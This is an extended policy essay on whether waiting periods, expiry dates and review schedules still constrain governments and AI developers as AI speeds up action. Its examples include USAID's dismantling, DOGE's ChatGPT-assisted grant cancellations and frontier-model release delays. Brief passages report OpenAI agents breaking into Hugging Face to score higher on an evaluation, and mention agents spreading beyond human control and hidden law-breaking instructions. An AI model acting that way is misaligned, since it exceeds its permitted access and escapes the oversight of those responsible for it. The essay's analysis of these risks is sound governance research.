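The 1973 law lets Congress require withdrawal by concurrent resolution. But a president can probably ignore such a resolution legally, because the Supreme Court decided in 1983 that Congress cannot overrule the executive without a chance for a veto. Trump was trying to negotiate a peace agreement at the time and called the vote "meaningless", according to Reuters' *Rebuking Trump, US Senate joins House in vote to end Iran war* (2026). The vote was still a public rebuke from a Congress that his own party controlled.

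The War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit failed mainly because the president could decide whether the clock was still running, and courts usually decline to hear such disputes. The Obama administration did something similar in 2011, when it argued that bombing Libya for more than 60 days did not count as "hostilities", partly because US forces faced little danger. If AI lets a government fight with fewer people at risk, future presidents could use that argument for much larger wars.

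An expiry date is more effective if someone outside the executive will refuse to cooperate after that date. A phone company can demand a valid legal order before it hands over messages, and the Treasury cannot lawfully pay soldiers without money from Congress. The two-year limit on army funding therefore gives Congress more control than the 60-day limit on fighting.

### Expiry dates for government AI

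A legislature could let a tax agency use an AI system for two years to choose whom to audit, after which the agency would have to stop unless the legislature voted to renew its permission. The vendor's contract and access to taxpayers' data should end on the same date. Otherwise the system could keep running on old approvals, as surveillance under Section 702 has.

The agency must also be able to work without the system. If it has dismissed the staff who used to select audits, legislators will have to choose between renewing the system and having no audits, and they will renew it. The agency could avoid this by keeping enough trained staff to take over and testing each year that they can.

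A fixed review date is not enough, because the system may change the day after a vote. US agencies have traditionally reauthorized the security of each computer system every three years, and sooner if the system changes significantly. The Food and Drug Administration lets manufacturers of medical devices that use AI get approval for a plan of future changes and then make those changes without a new application. Other changes that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness still need further review.

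For government AI, the review should normally finish before a new version takes effect, with the old version in use until then. An urgent security fix could be installed at once and reviewed afterwards. Suppose an agency that pays housing benefits must seek review of any update that changes more than 5% of the system's decisions. It could install four updates that each change 4%, up to 16% in total, without any review. To prevent this, reviewers should compare each update with the last version they approved. They should also treat new tools or access to new data as changes, since these can make a system much more powerful even if the model stays the same.

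Lawmakers have started to put review dates in AI laws. California's SB 53, a law on the safety of the most advanced models, requires a state department to recommend each year whether to update key definitions. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the European Commission to consider each year whether to change its lists of banned and high-risk uses. The Commission must also evaluate the whole act by August 2029 and every four years after that.

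If officials ignore the findings of these reviews, nothing expires. The EU act also lets the Commission amend some of the act's technical provisions for five years, but this power renews automatically for another five unless the European Parliament or the member governments object.

### How often to review

Five years is a common interval for reviewing laws but a very long time in AI. If the time horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would grow roughly a hundred-thousandfold before the first review, though that is too far beyond the data to be a useful forecast. Even at the older pace of one doubling every seven months, it would grow about 380-fold. If a vendor replaces its model every six months, an agency will have used ten models by the time of the review, and evidence about the first few will be of little help in judging the current one.

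More frequent reviews leave less time for each. If a government has 100 important AI systems and its reviewers can work a total of 1,000 days a year, they can spend 10 days on each review if every system is reviewed annually, or 20 days if every system is reviewed every two years.

| Interval | Reviews per year | Working days per review | Growth in time horizon between reviews, at 3.6 months per doubling |
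|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 20 | 50 | About 100,000 times |
| 1 year | 100 | 10 | 10 times |
| 3 months | 400 | 2.5 | 1.8 times |

Reviewers with two and a half days per system will probably rely on the agency's own report, which AI can make long and persuasive. Legislators have even less time, and the public would struggle to follow 400 decisions a year. Frequent renewal could then become a formality that gives each system new official approval every three months.

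The reviewers could instead spend most of their time on systems that have changed. If 20 of the 100 change significantly in a year, they could spend 40 days on each of those and two and a half on each of the others, still within 1,000 days. Legislators could vote every year or two on whether the agency should have the power at all, and leave each new version to the reviewers. The reviewers should fully review a random sample of the systems reported as unchanged, because an agency that wants to avoid scrutiny has a reason to report that nothing has changed.

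## Whether delay binds a government that acts faster with AI

A government that uses AI can act before the institutions that check it can respond, make more proposals than anyone can examine, or act in ways that no procedure covers. A waiting period works well against early action, less well against large numbers of proposals, and not at all against acts outside its scope.

### Acting before a check responds

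Suppose a government wants to close 60 regional offices one after another, and a court needs 60 days to decide whether the closures are legal. If each closure takes 30 days, the government will have closed two offices by the time the court rules. If AI helps it close one a day, it will have closed all 60. But if the law requires 60 days' public notice before any office closes, none will have closed when the court rules, however fast the government works.

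| Time to close one office | Offices closed by the ruling, with no waiting period | Offices closed by the ruling, with a 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 2 | 0 |
| 10 days | 6 | 0 |
| 1 day | 60 | 0 |

If a check takes T days and each step takes s days, the government completes T/s steps before the check is complete. If a government closes one office a day, a court would have to rule within two days to limit it to two closures. With a 60-day suspensive delay, no office can close during the wait, so the court only has to rule before the wait ends. But if the government gave notice of all the closures at the start and nobody has stopped them by day 60, it can close every office on day 61.

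### Making more proposals than reviewers can examine

Suppose a legislature's staff have 2,000 working hours to examine the proposals that arrive during a 60-day wait. They can spend 200 hours on each of 10 proposals but only 20 hours on each of 100, even though the wait is the same length in both cases.

If a proper examination takes 100 hours, the staff can examine only 20 of the 100 proposals. If they choose at random, a government that hides one harmful proposal among 99 harmless ones has an 80% chance of avoiding a proper examination of it. The staff can do better by spending five hours on each proposal and using the remaining 1,500 hours to examine the 15 that look most dangerous. This works if five hours is enough to notice the danger, which the government can try to prevent by drafting carefully.

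AI can help the staff too. If it cuts a proper examination to 20 hours, they can examine all 100 proposals. But the government decides how many to send, and it can respond by sending 500. It is limited by how many proposals it can defend in court and carry out, and AI raises that limit as well.

### Choosing an act that needs no procedure

Emergency tariffs and interim final rules rely on exceptions to ordinary procedures, but many other government acts are not subject to comparable procedures at all. The Administrative Procedure Act exempts policy statements, internal organization, personnel matters, grants and contracts from its notice-and-comment requirements, although other laws may restrict these acts.

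An agency could weaken a rule on factory noise without spending a year repealing it. It could publish guidance that interprets the rule narrowly, or tell inspectors to stop enforcing it. Rozenshtein points out that courts presume they cannot review decisions not to enforce a law, because agencies have too few people to pursue every violation. Agencies can also set policy through procurement. An agency that buys software to flag benefit claims for investigation must choose how suspicious a claim has to look, and it may make that choice in a contract that few outsiders read.

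AI also lets a government enforce a law much more strictly without changing it. Suppose the fine for a minor offence is $1,000 and inspectors catch one violation in 50, so the average violation costs the offender $20. If software detects and fines every violation, the average cost rises to $1,000. Rozenshtein argues that Congress set many harsh penalties on the assumption that officials would ignore minor cases. Full enforcement would therefore produce more punishment than Congress intended, and no second reading or comment period would delay it.

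### How the government dismantled USAID

The 2025 dismantling of the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which managed most American foreign aid, is the clearest recent example of a government that moved faster than the courts could respond. Most of the dates below come from *Overview of President Trump's Executive Actions on Global Health* (2025), a chronology by the health policy research organization KFF.

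| Date in 2025 | Day | Government action | Court action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January | 0 | President Trump orders a 90-day pause in foreign aid | |
| 24 January | 4 | USAID calls for stop-work orders on existing projects | |
| 27 January | 7 | Senior career staff go on leave and hundreds of others lose their jobs | |
| 3 February | 14 | The headquarters closes | |
| 7 February | 18 | | A judge stops the government from putting more staff on leave |
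| 13 February | 24 | | A judge orders the government to lift the freeze on existing awards |
| 21 February | 32 | | The order protecting staff ends |
| 5 March | 44 | | The Supreme Court refuses to cancel the funding order |
| 10 March | 49 | Secretary of State Marco Rubio announces the end of 83% of programs | A judge issues a longer-lasting order against the freeze |
| 18 March | 57 | | Another judge orders the government to reverse parts of the shutdown |
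| 28 March | 67 | The State Department announces that it will close USAID | An appeals court suspends the 18 March order |
| 1 July | 162 | USAID closes | |

The judge's order that the government lift the funding freeze came three days after the first of the two lawsuits that prompted it, which was not slow by the courts' own standards. But those plaintiffs had sued three weeks after the freeze began, and by then aid projects had stopped and the headquarters was shut.

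The government was also slow to obey. Nearly two weeks after the funding order, the judge found no sign that it had complied, according to Fortune (2025). SCOTUSblog reports that he then gave the government 36 hours to pay for finished work, and that it asked the Supreme Court for a pause. The same day, an internal memo set out a plan to cut 90% of USAID's contracts abroad, according to Roots of Development, a nonprofit. Officials were thus preparing to make most of the temporary freeze permanent while the courts were still considering it.

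USAID had stronger legal protection than any 60-day wait could give it. The Congressional Research Service explains that Congress made the agency independent in 1998 and that the president's temporary power to reorganize it expired in 1999. Abolishing it therefore required an act of Congress. But the administration could stop USAID from working without formally abolishing it. It put staff on leave, ended contracts and closed the building, all of which it could do by internal order.

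Judge Theodore Chuang wrote on 18 March that shutting down USAID "on an accelerated basis" had probably violated the Constitution (Swasey, 2025, *Federal judge rules Trump's USAID shutdown likely violated the Constitution*). The ruling had little lasting effect. Ten days later, the State Department announced the closure, several hours before the appeals court acted (Steakin and Bruggeman, 2025, *After months of cuts, State Department says it's officially shuttering USAID*). The department told Congress that the workforce would fall from 13,000 to fewer than 900 (Elcano Royal Institute, *America adrift*).

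Foreign aid money was easier to restore than USAID itself, because Congress can vote for money every year but cannot quickly bring back experienced staff or local clinics that have closed. In early 2026 Devex (2026), a news site about international development, welcomed a bipartisan bill to spend $50 billion on foreign aid as a chance to at least have a debate. The State Department's new bureau for disaster relief has just over 200 direct employees, about a third of the number who did similar work at USAID (Bloomberg Government's *Trump Reorganizes Foreign Aid at Fraction of USAID’s Size* (2026)).

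The courts failed to save USAID partly because the government acted quickly, but also because judges disagreed about the law. The appeals court might have allowed the shutdown even if the government had waited. In August 2025, another appeals court partly overturned the funding order because it thought the plaintiffs had no right to bring that kind of claim. A month later, the Supreme Court let the administration withhold $4 billion while the case continued.

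A 60-day wait before the first stop-work orders would still have made a large difference. It would have ended in late March, after judges had time to consider the funding freeze and the shutdown, and most projects would still have been running. The government could then have closed them if it won in court, and the agency would still have existed if it lost. But the wait would have helped only if officials obeyed it, and they had already ignored the requirement for a vote in Congress.

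### How much AI contributed

There is no public evidence that AI played a significant part in dismantling USAID. Officials mostly used orders that any government could have issued decades ago. Rubio testified that he personally reviewed and terminated each award, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration’s Foreign Assistance Review*. The first round of cuts followed a six-week review and covered about 5,200 contracts. If Rubio had spent ten hours a day on the review, every day, he would have had less than five minutes for each contract.

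The dismantling of USAID is therefore evidence about speed, which officials achieved by cutting deliberation short. AI could make a similar operation easier to repeat by matching thousands of contracts to their termination clauses, writing a separate letter for each and drafting replies to the lawsuits. A small team that could dismantle one agency in two months might then be able to work on ten at once.

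AI had a documented role in the cancellation of more than 1,400 humanities grants. DOGE employees asked ChatGPT whether projects related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). According to the federal judge's ruling, *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026), two DOGE employees first met the leaders of the National Endowment for the Humanities on 12 March 2025 and sent most of the termination notices three weeks later, on 2 April. A senior official who had worked at the agency for about two decades could recall only "a couple" of earlier terminations.

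Even here, AI saved less time than it might seem from the numbers. ChatGPT processed only the short project descriptions in a spreadsheet. At two minutes each, one person could have read 1,400 of them in about 47 hours, or a little over a working week. The DOGE employees saved more time by not reading the applications or the expert reviews.

ChatGPT's larger role was to supply reasons. The agency's staff had already rated the grants, and one of the DOGE employees gave ChatGPT the ones staff had marked as not applicable to the president's orders. It labelled a history of the plastics industry as DEI because the industry had influenced city governments. The tool helped two people with no experience of the subject override the agency's staff.

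The court was more successful at stopping this AI-assisted act than other courts were at stopping the dismantling of USAID. In July 2025 McMahon suspended the terminations and barred the government from spending the money elsewhere, so the money was still available when she permanently blocked the terminations on 7 May 2026, 400 days after most of the notices went out (Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* (2026)). Some harm was still permanent. One scholar lost a fellowship that depended on a grant, and others had taken leave from their jobs. State humanities councils won a related case in Oregon, but only after many had laid off staff and cancelled programs, according to WBHM's *Federal judge rules cuts to humanities grants were ‘unlawful’*.

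The ruling also shows why review after an AI-assisted act can take so long. The government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned ChatGPT. It produced about 3,700 more after the judge ordered it to.

### Officials who slow a president down

Much of the delay inside a government comes from its own employees, who ask for legal advice, point out practical problems, and sometimes stall policies they dislike. Rozenshtein argues that this has limited presidents more than constitutional law has, because nobody can supervise nearly three million people. President Harry Truman predicted that his successor, the general Dwight Eisenhower, would give orders from the Oval Office and nothing would happen.

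Rozenshtein expects AI to remove this limit by acting as a "cognitive proxy" for the president. The White House could train a model on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts, then use it to check memos and decisions throughout the government. Staff could periodically show the president a sample of its answers and correct it. A president who now has time for perhaps 30 major issues could then have an opinion on every wetlands permit.

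The humanities case offers some support for this argument. One of the DOGE employees testified that their team moved fast partly so that government employees could not drag their feet. Michael McDonald, the agency's acting head, asked the team to spare grants where ChatGPT's explanation showed no link to DEI. They refused and sent the notices under his name. But McDonald gave way mostly because of political pressure. He did not know that anyone had used ChatGPT, and he believed the decision was DOGE's.

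O'Keefe and colleagues describe other checks a government might lose if AI agents replaced officials. An official can refuse an illegal order, and may fear that a later administration will prosecute those who obeyed. Officials also leak information. The public learned of the torture of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq because people inside the government spoke up, whereas agencies would probably build AI agents to keep secrets. An agent could also act online without revealing that it belonged to the government, leaving its victims unsure whom to sue.

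Their research agenda treats much of this as unsettled. They ask which kinds of AI are most dangerous, how injunctions can still work when coordinated government action outpaces the courts, and whether AI agents could obey court orders automatically. They also ask whether Congress should have to approve individual AI systems for particular jobs, and how to confirm that a system contains no hidden instructions to break the law.

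Human resistance works partly like an unwritten waiting period. If 500 officials must each carry out part of an order, some will ask whether it is legal, and someone may sue while they wait for an answer. If software carries out all 500 parts in an hour, the only delay left will be one written into law.

### Why 3,611 uses of AI do not measure power

In April 2026 the White House budget office published a list of 3,611 uses of AI at 56 federal agencies. *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) expresses alarm at the growth in the list and at plans to hand sensitive functions to AI. Some of the plans may warrant alarm, but the number of uses is a poor measure of how much power AI has given the executive.

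Even the growth rate of reported federal AI uses is uncertain. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports a 105% increase from 1,757 the year before. ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* (2026) puts the earlier year's total at about 2,133, which makes the increase 69%, and attributes part of the increase to expanded reporting.

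The list also includes plans. Only about half of the uses (1,818) had reached a pilot or full deployment, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that agencies classed 445 uses, or 12%, as "high-impact", meaning that AI's output is the principal basis for certain important decisions. That definition can leave out a tool that strongly influences the official who formally decides. Between the two latest lists, agencies removed the equivalent label from 32 uses, including nine in law enforcement. In more than half of these cases, they did so because AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

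Counting AI tools gives one that summarizes meetings the same weight as one that helps choose whom to investigate. The count also misses some of the most consequential uses. Brookings notes that the list leaves out AI deployed through DOGE, so the total would not include the use of ChatGPT that helped to cancel over $100 million in humanities grants. A better measure would record how many people each system affects, whether an official can overrule it in practice, and how hard its decisions are to reverse.

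### Why a faster government may be slow to arrive

Brookings also describes serious obstacles to adoption. Of more than 56,000 technical jobs the federal government has advertised since 2016, under 3% explicitly mentioned AI skills. Agencies start planning their budgets a year and a half before the money becomes available, so the AI they planned to buy may be out of date by then. Five large agencies account for over half of all reported uses of AI.

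A government can buy a good AI system and still act slowly. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes a government that used AI to find fraudulent firms. Even after inspectors confirmed that some of the firms did not exist, the tax department acted slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear process for following up. The paper also warns that private groups could adopt advanced AI so much faster than the government that it can no longer govern them, which is the opposite danger to an overpowerful state.

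In the conversation *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, law professor Jack Goldsmith doubts that the government is competent enough to build fellow law professor Rozenshtein's system in the next three to five years. Rozenshtein agrees that it could not soon control everything, but thinks it could automate narrower work such as scoring asylum applications. Reports suggested that DOGE had tried to use an AI model to assess federal employees' emails about their week's work, though Rozenshtein does not know how far it got. He also argues that AI need not be perfect to matter, because making a president even 10% more powerful would be a major change.

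These obstacles protect the government as a whole less than they seem to, because one agency can act very fast even when adoption across 56 agencies is slow. The humanities cancellations needed only a chatbot and two people whom the agency's head felt unable to refuse, with no new budget, specialist staff or purchasing process.

### The case for more presidential control

Goldsmith also asks why greater presidential control would be bad. Voters elect the president but not the officials who obstruct a policy. If a president wins an election by promising to pay disability benefits faster, an office that ignores an instruction to do so frustrates the voters as well as the president. AI could also treat similar claims more consistently than thousands of officials do. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that helping presidents carry out their policies has significant benefits.

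Rozenshtein replies that a balance between the president, Congress and the civil service may reflect the public's wishes better. Goldsmith suggests that the danger would be smaller if AI had to follow the law, but Rozenshtein says nobody is yet sure how to build such a system. Goldsmith adds that a president can learn from deliberation. A model that predicts what the president would say about a dam is of little use if the president has never heard that the rock beneath it is cracked.

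Democratic control is a good reason to let a president quickly change how an office answers letters or which claims it handles first, because the next president can reverse these changes. It is a weaker reason to let a president dismantle an agency before Congress or the courts can respond. Voters who choose a different president four years later should be able to get a different foreign aid policy, but they cannot get it quickly if almost everyone who knew how to deliver the aid has left.

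## AI companies and other actors outside public procedure

A company usually needs no legal authority to train, use or release an AI model, because the law lets people and companies do whatever it does not forbid. A president, by contrast, needs legal authority to close an agency, even if no court checks in time. Second chambers, comment periods and filibusters restrain public authority, but they can also prolong the time a company faces no rule, because they delay the rules that would forbid what it is doing.

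In California, a single veto player had this effect. In 2024 the governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill passed by the legislature that would have required developers to test their most advanced models before launch. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, SB 53, which the governor signed a year later, has no such testing requirement. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but it doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. A company that launches a new model every two months could launch nine in that time.

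In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to greet another tree. Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the AI companies those institutions are struggling to keep up with.

### Courts, customers and existing regulators

Even without an AI law, people whom a model harms can sue its developer, customers can switch to a competitor, and regulators can use powers they already have. The threat of having to pay damages also gives a company a reason to test its models before release.

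That reason weakens when the damage could exceed what the company can pay. Suppose releasing a model early would earn a company $500 million but would carry a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, twice the gain. But if the company is worth $20 billion, it cannot lose more than that, so its own expected loss is $200 million and it does better by releasing early. New laws do not always add to the threat. The RAISE Act gives injured people no right to sue under it and leaves enforcement to the state's attorney general, according to the insurance publisher IRMI.

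Customers press AI companies for both stronger and looser safeguards. A hospital may refuse a model that leaks patient records, but Anthropic reported in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that many users of one of its models complained that the safeguards blocked too much. Regulators with existing powers can act faster than courts or customers. Anthropic issued its statement in response to a US government order that made it switch off the same model three days after release.

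### State deadlines that stop nothing

Three US states have passed laws on the most advanced AI models, aimed mainly at the largest developers. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the newest, SB 315, which goes further than the others by requiring independent audits.

| Law | Deadline | When the clock starts | Must the developer stop anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if harm is imminent | A serious safety incident | No |
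| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Report within 72 hours | A serious safety incident | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Independent audit every year from January 2028 | A fixed date | No |

After a model causes an incident, the developer has three days to tell New York and 15 days to tell California, and it can keep the model running throughout. Both requirements therefore provide for review after the fact. California's legislators intended this, and Brookings describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later regulation without freezing the technology.

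The laws may still cause some delay indirectly. California can fine a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework, so a company's promise in its framework to hold back a dangerous model is legally enforceable. An auditor in Illinois could find out whether the company kept that promise. But the company writes the framework and can revise it.

### Anthropic's two-month wait

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release, although neither the law nor its own safety policy required it to. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic gave the model only to selected organizations that maintain important software, so that they could fix such flaws first.

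Anthropic said it would offer models of this class widely once it had safeguards to block their most dangerous outputs. The software developer Simon Willison, who was not among the chosen partners, thought the extra time for security teams was a reasonable trade-off.

The wait ended after 63 days, on 9 June, when the company released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes separate AI systems that detect requests about hacking and most requests about biology or chemistry, and pass them to a weaker model. Outsiders tried for more than 1,000 hours to find a general way around these safeguards and failed, although the UK's AI Security Institute made some progress in a brief test. A version without the hacking safeguards remained restricted.

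Anthropic used the delay to improve its safeguards, and its partners had two months to repair software. But the company alone decided when to end the delay, and it admitted accepting safeguards that were too broad so that it could release the model sooner.

### Whether any government makes developers wait

The US government soon overruled Anthropic's decision. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart. To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer. The company said the order gave no details of the security concern, which the company understood to be a method of bypassing the safeguards. Anthropic argued that the method had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

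The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that the government lifted the controls after Anthropic added safeguards. Customers regained access on 1 July, 19 days after losing it. OpenAI had planned an open launch of its new GPT-5.6 models, but at the government's request it gave them only to a small group of partners on 26 June. The government cleared an open launch on 8 July.

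These delays did not come from a waiting period set by law. The White House's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government up to 30 days with a powerful model before they share it with other trusted partners. A draft had allowed 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group (2026). By its terms, the order does not authorize mandatory licensing. The administration could not lawfully have imposed licensing without a new law or some existing statutory power, according to an article in Just Security.

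Export controls are such a power, and developers now know that the government will use them. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* therefore calls the scheme voluntary in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the other side of politics, largely agrees. For the general public, OpenAI's 12 days worked like a suspensive delay, whatever their legal basis.

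However, they gave very few people time to deliberate. The administration finished its framework in August but did not publish it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). In mid-October it was still unclear which models the framework covered, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Outsiders cannot object to a test they have not seen, and a company that depends on officials' goodwill may not want to object. Slow legislation therefore helped to produce a substitute that was fast and secretive.

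The EU does not seem to impose a fixed wait before release either. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, and to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the act's threshold. Developers do not have to wait for approval, but the Commission can later ask them to restrict or withdraw a model.

China comes closest, since companies there must assess and register generative AI services that could influence public opinion, and in practice they need the regulator's agreement before a public launch. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that China has turned registration into licensing and now has a veto over AI products. The rules set no standard waiting period, serve largely to control the services' output, and do not cover models that a company uses only in-house.

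### Use inside the company

Even a strict waiting period before release would leave a company free to use the model itself. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the company announced it and 15 weeks before the public got a model of its class. Anthropic held a 24-hour review before widespread internal use, the first time it had done so, but it found problems in its safety processes after staff had started using the model.

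A model can do damage before its release. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. The models involved were unreleased, so delaying their release would not have prevented the break-in.

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, draws on more than two dozen sources and reports that many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest models. Some people in the debate would keep future models for internal use, and others would stop training them. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

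Internal use can also shorten the time outsiders have to examine a model. If a company spends a 90-day wait using its new model to build the next one, the public may start examining the first model just as the company replaces it. Officials learn a little more than the public, because California law requires large developers to send the state confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, and New York requires incident reports to state whether the incident involved internal use. The research institute LawAI considers companies' voluntary reports insufficient and wants officials to be able to investigate serious incidents.

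A delay that covers internal use has to come before training or before staff get access. Companies have sometimes imposed such delays on themselves. OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic says it delayed the training of a recent model to improve security.

### When waiting means losing ground

The usual objection to such restraint is that anyone who waits falls behind those who don't. Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company might prefer a general slowdown but each does better by racing, whatever the others do. The US Treasury made the same argument about countries when it responded to calls for a slowdown by saying that the United States cannot pause because China won't (Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026)).

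How much a company loses by delaying a release depends on who else has to wait. Suppose company A has a model ready now, company B will have an equally good one in two months, and a release delay lasts three months.

| Who has to wait | A releases after | B releases after |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 months | 2 months |
| Only A | 3 months | 2 months |
| Both | 3 months | 5 months |

A loses its lead only if it waits alone, and even then it would keep the lead if B were four months behind. The same reasoning applies to countries. The Center for American Progress says OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have a clear lead, so a wait shorter than that lead would not put a Chinese developer ahead, even if only American companies waited.

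The effect of a delay also depends on what is delayed. A developer that releases every model 30 days late stays 30 days behind where it would have been, but does not fall further behind with each model. With the time horizon doubling every 3.6 months, 30 days corresponds to a factor of about 1.2 in time horizon, and the 90 days in the draft order to about 1.8. A pause in training puts a developer further behind the longer it lasts, because competitors keep improving their models. Release delays can also have some of this effect if the lost sales would have paid for research.

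Anthropic's wait in spring 2026 does not seem to have hurt it much. Anthropic reported that Fable 5 was the best model on nearly every benchmark it tested. During the wait, the company kept using Mythos Preview and charged partners more than twice Fable 5's price for it. This is only one case, and Anthropic was already ahead. A company in third place might have suffered more.

Many people in the industry want a government to solve the problem. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, asked the US government to help build tools for slowing development if that became necessary. Signing a statement takes little effort, but companies have a good reason to want the government involved, since competitors that agree among themselves to hold back products may break antitrust law.

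Anthropic has argued in a report that a meaningful pause would need several leading companies in several countries to agree, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Fudan University's summary of the report says that one company pausing alone would accomplish much less. It could still accomplish something, as when Anthropic's partners got two months to fix their software even though nobody else had agreed to wait.

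### Relocation and the limits of one country's delay

A company that dislikes a rule can move its offices, train its models elsewhere or stop selling in the place that made the rule. Moving offices helps little if the law applies wherever people use the model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the laws of California, New York and Illinois have become a de facto national standard because developers operate throughout the country. To avoid all three laws, a company would have to stop selling to about a fifth of the US population.

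Smaller markets have less leverage. In December 2026 Jonathan Reynolds, the minister who had taken the UK's steel bill through the Commons in a few hours, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. He warned that Britain could lose access to technology developed abroad if it acted alone, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). He had reason to stress that danger because he opposed the law, and nobody knows whether a developer would abandon the British market over a short wait.

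Another government can also keep testers from using a waiting period to examine a model by asking the company to withhold it. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) cites a report that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners.

Because the United States has a large market and is home to the leading developers, one order from Washington could switch off Fable 5 worldwide. But the US government cannot make a Chinese company wait before selling to customers in Brazil. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that American limits could let Chinese developers win in such markets. No country can recall a model once its developer has published the weights, the numbers that make it work, because people may already have copied them.

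Some future actors may have no home country. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has described AI agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks beyond human control. If such agents appeared, officials might have no company to send an order to, so any delay would have to come before someone released the agents.

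## Designs that keep deliberation when actions speed up

The two main ways to keep fast actions from becoming irreversible before anyone has examined them are to delay the actions or to speed up the review. Most proposals concern governments rather than companies.

### Making irreversible acts wait

In the United States, people who challenge a government decision in court usually have to persuade a judge to suspend it during the case. In Germany, by contrast, a formal objection to an administrative order, such as an order to demolish a house, normally suspends the order. Exceptions apply to taxes and urgent police measures. An authority can also insist on immediate enforcement if it explains in writing why this is necessary, but a court can then restore the suspension.

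A legislature could extend this default to all government acts that are hard to undo. The government would have to announce each act and then wait 60 days, or longer if a judge needed more time to rule on a challenge. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) proposes a narrower rule, a compulsory pause before officials approve high-stakes decisions that AI has prepared. Suspending acts by default would also give courts some of the time that O'Keefe and colleagues fear they will lose.

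The law would have to define "hard to undo". It could require the agency to publish an estimate of how long it would take to restore the previous situation and how much that would cost. Agencies would have a reason to underestimate both, so challengers should be able to dispute the estimate while the act is on hold. The law should also assess related acts together, because putting one employee on leave is easy to reverse, but putting thousands on leave can destroy an agency.

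A government could ignore the rule, as US officials ignored the requirement for a vote in Congress when they dismantled USAID. The rule would be harder to ignore if actions taken too early had no legal effect. A contractor who received a termination letter on day 10 could then keep working and would have a legal right to payment.

The most serious objection to a waiting period is that delay can also cause irreversible harm. If the UK had waited 60 days to pass its steel law, the country's last blast furnaces might have closed for good. An emergency exception could let the government take only the steps needed to keep its options open. Ministers could have ordered the company to keep the furnaces running for a month while Parliament considered the wider powers they wanted. Requiring a larger majority for each renewal, as Ackerman proposes, could limit how long the exception lasts.

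### Matching review time to the workload

In the earlier example of a legislature facing a flood of proposals, each proposal took 100 hours to examine properly, and the staff could examine only 20 in 60 days, or one every three days. Suppose the law makes each proposal wait 60 days or until the staff have had time to examine it, whichever is later. If the government files 100 proposals on one day, 20 can take effect on day 60, but the last must wait until day 300.

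The backlog grows quickly if the government keeps filing at that rate.

| Proposals filed every 60 days | Still waiting after 360 days | Wait for the next proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 60 days |
| 30 | 60 | About 6 months |
| 100 | 480 | About 4 years |

Under this rule, a government that floods its reviewers with proposals mainly delays its own work, so it has a reason to file only the proposals it cares about. It could safely move urgent ones to the front of the queue, because each would still get its 100 hours. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* recommends a limit for agencies' own use of AI-written text, and the rule would extend that limit to outside reviewers.

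The government could try to evade the rule by combining 100 changes in one proposal. The law should therefore measure the size of proposals as well as their number, preferably by counting separate legal changes. Page counts would be a poor measure, since AI can easily shorten a text without changing what it does.

A larger problem is that a hostile legislature could use the queue as a veto by cutting the review staff. Halving the staff would double the wait. A maximum wait would prevent this, but it would also bring back the shortage of review time. If 100 proposals arrive every 60 days and all eventually take effect, the staff can spend an average of only 20 hours on each, however long the maximum is.

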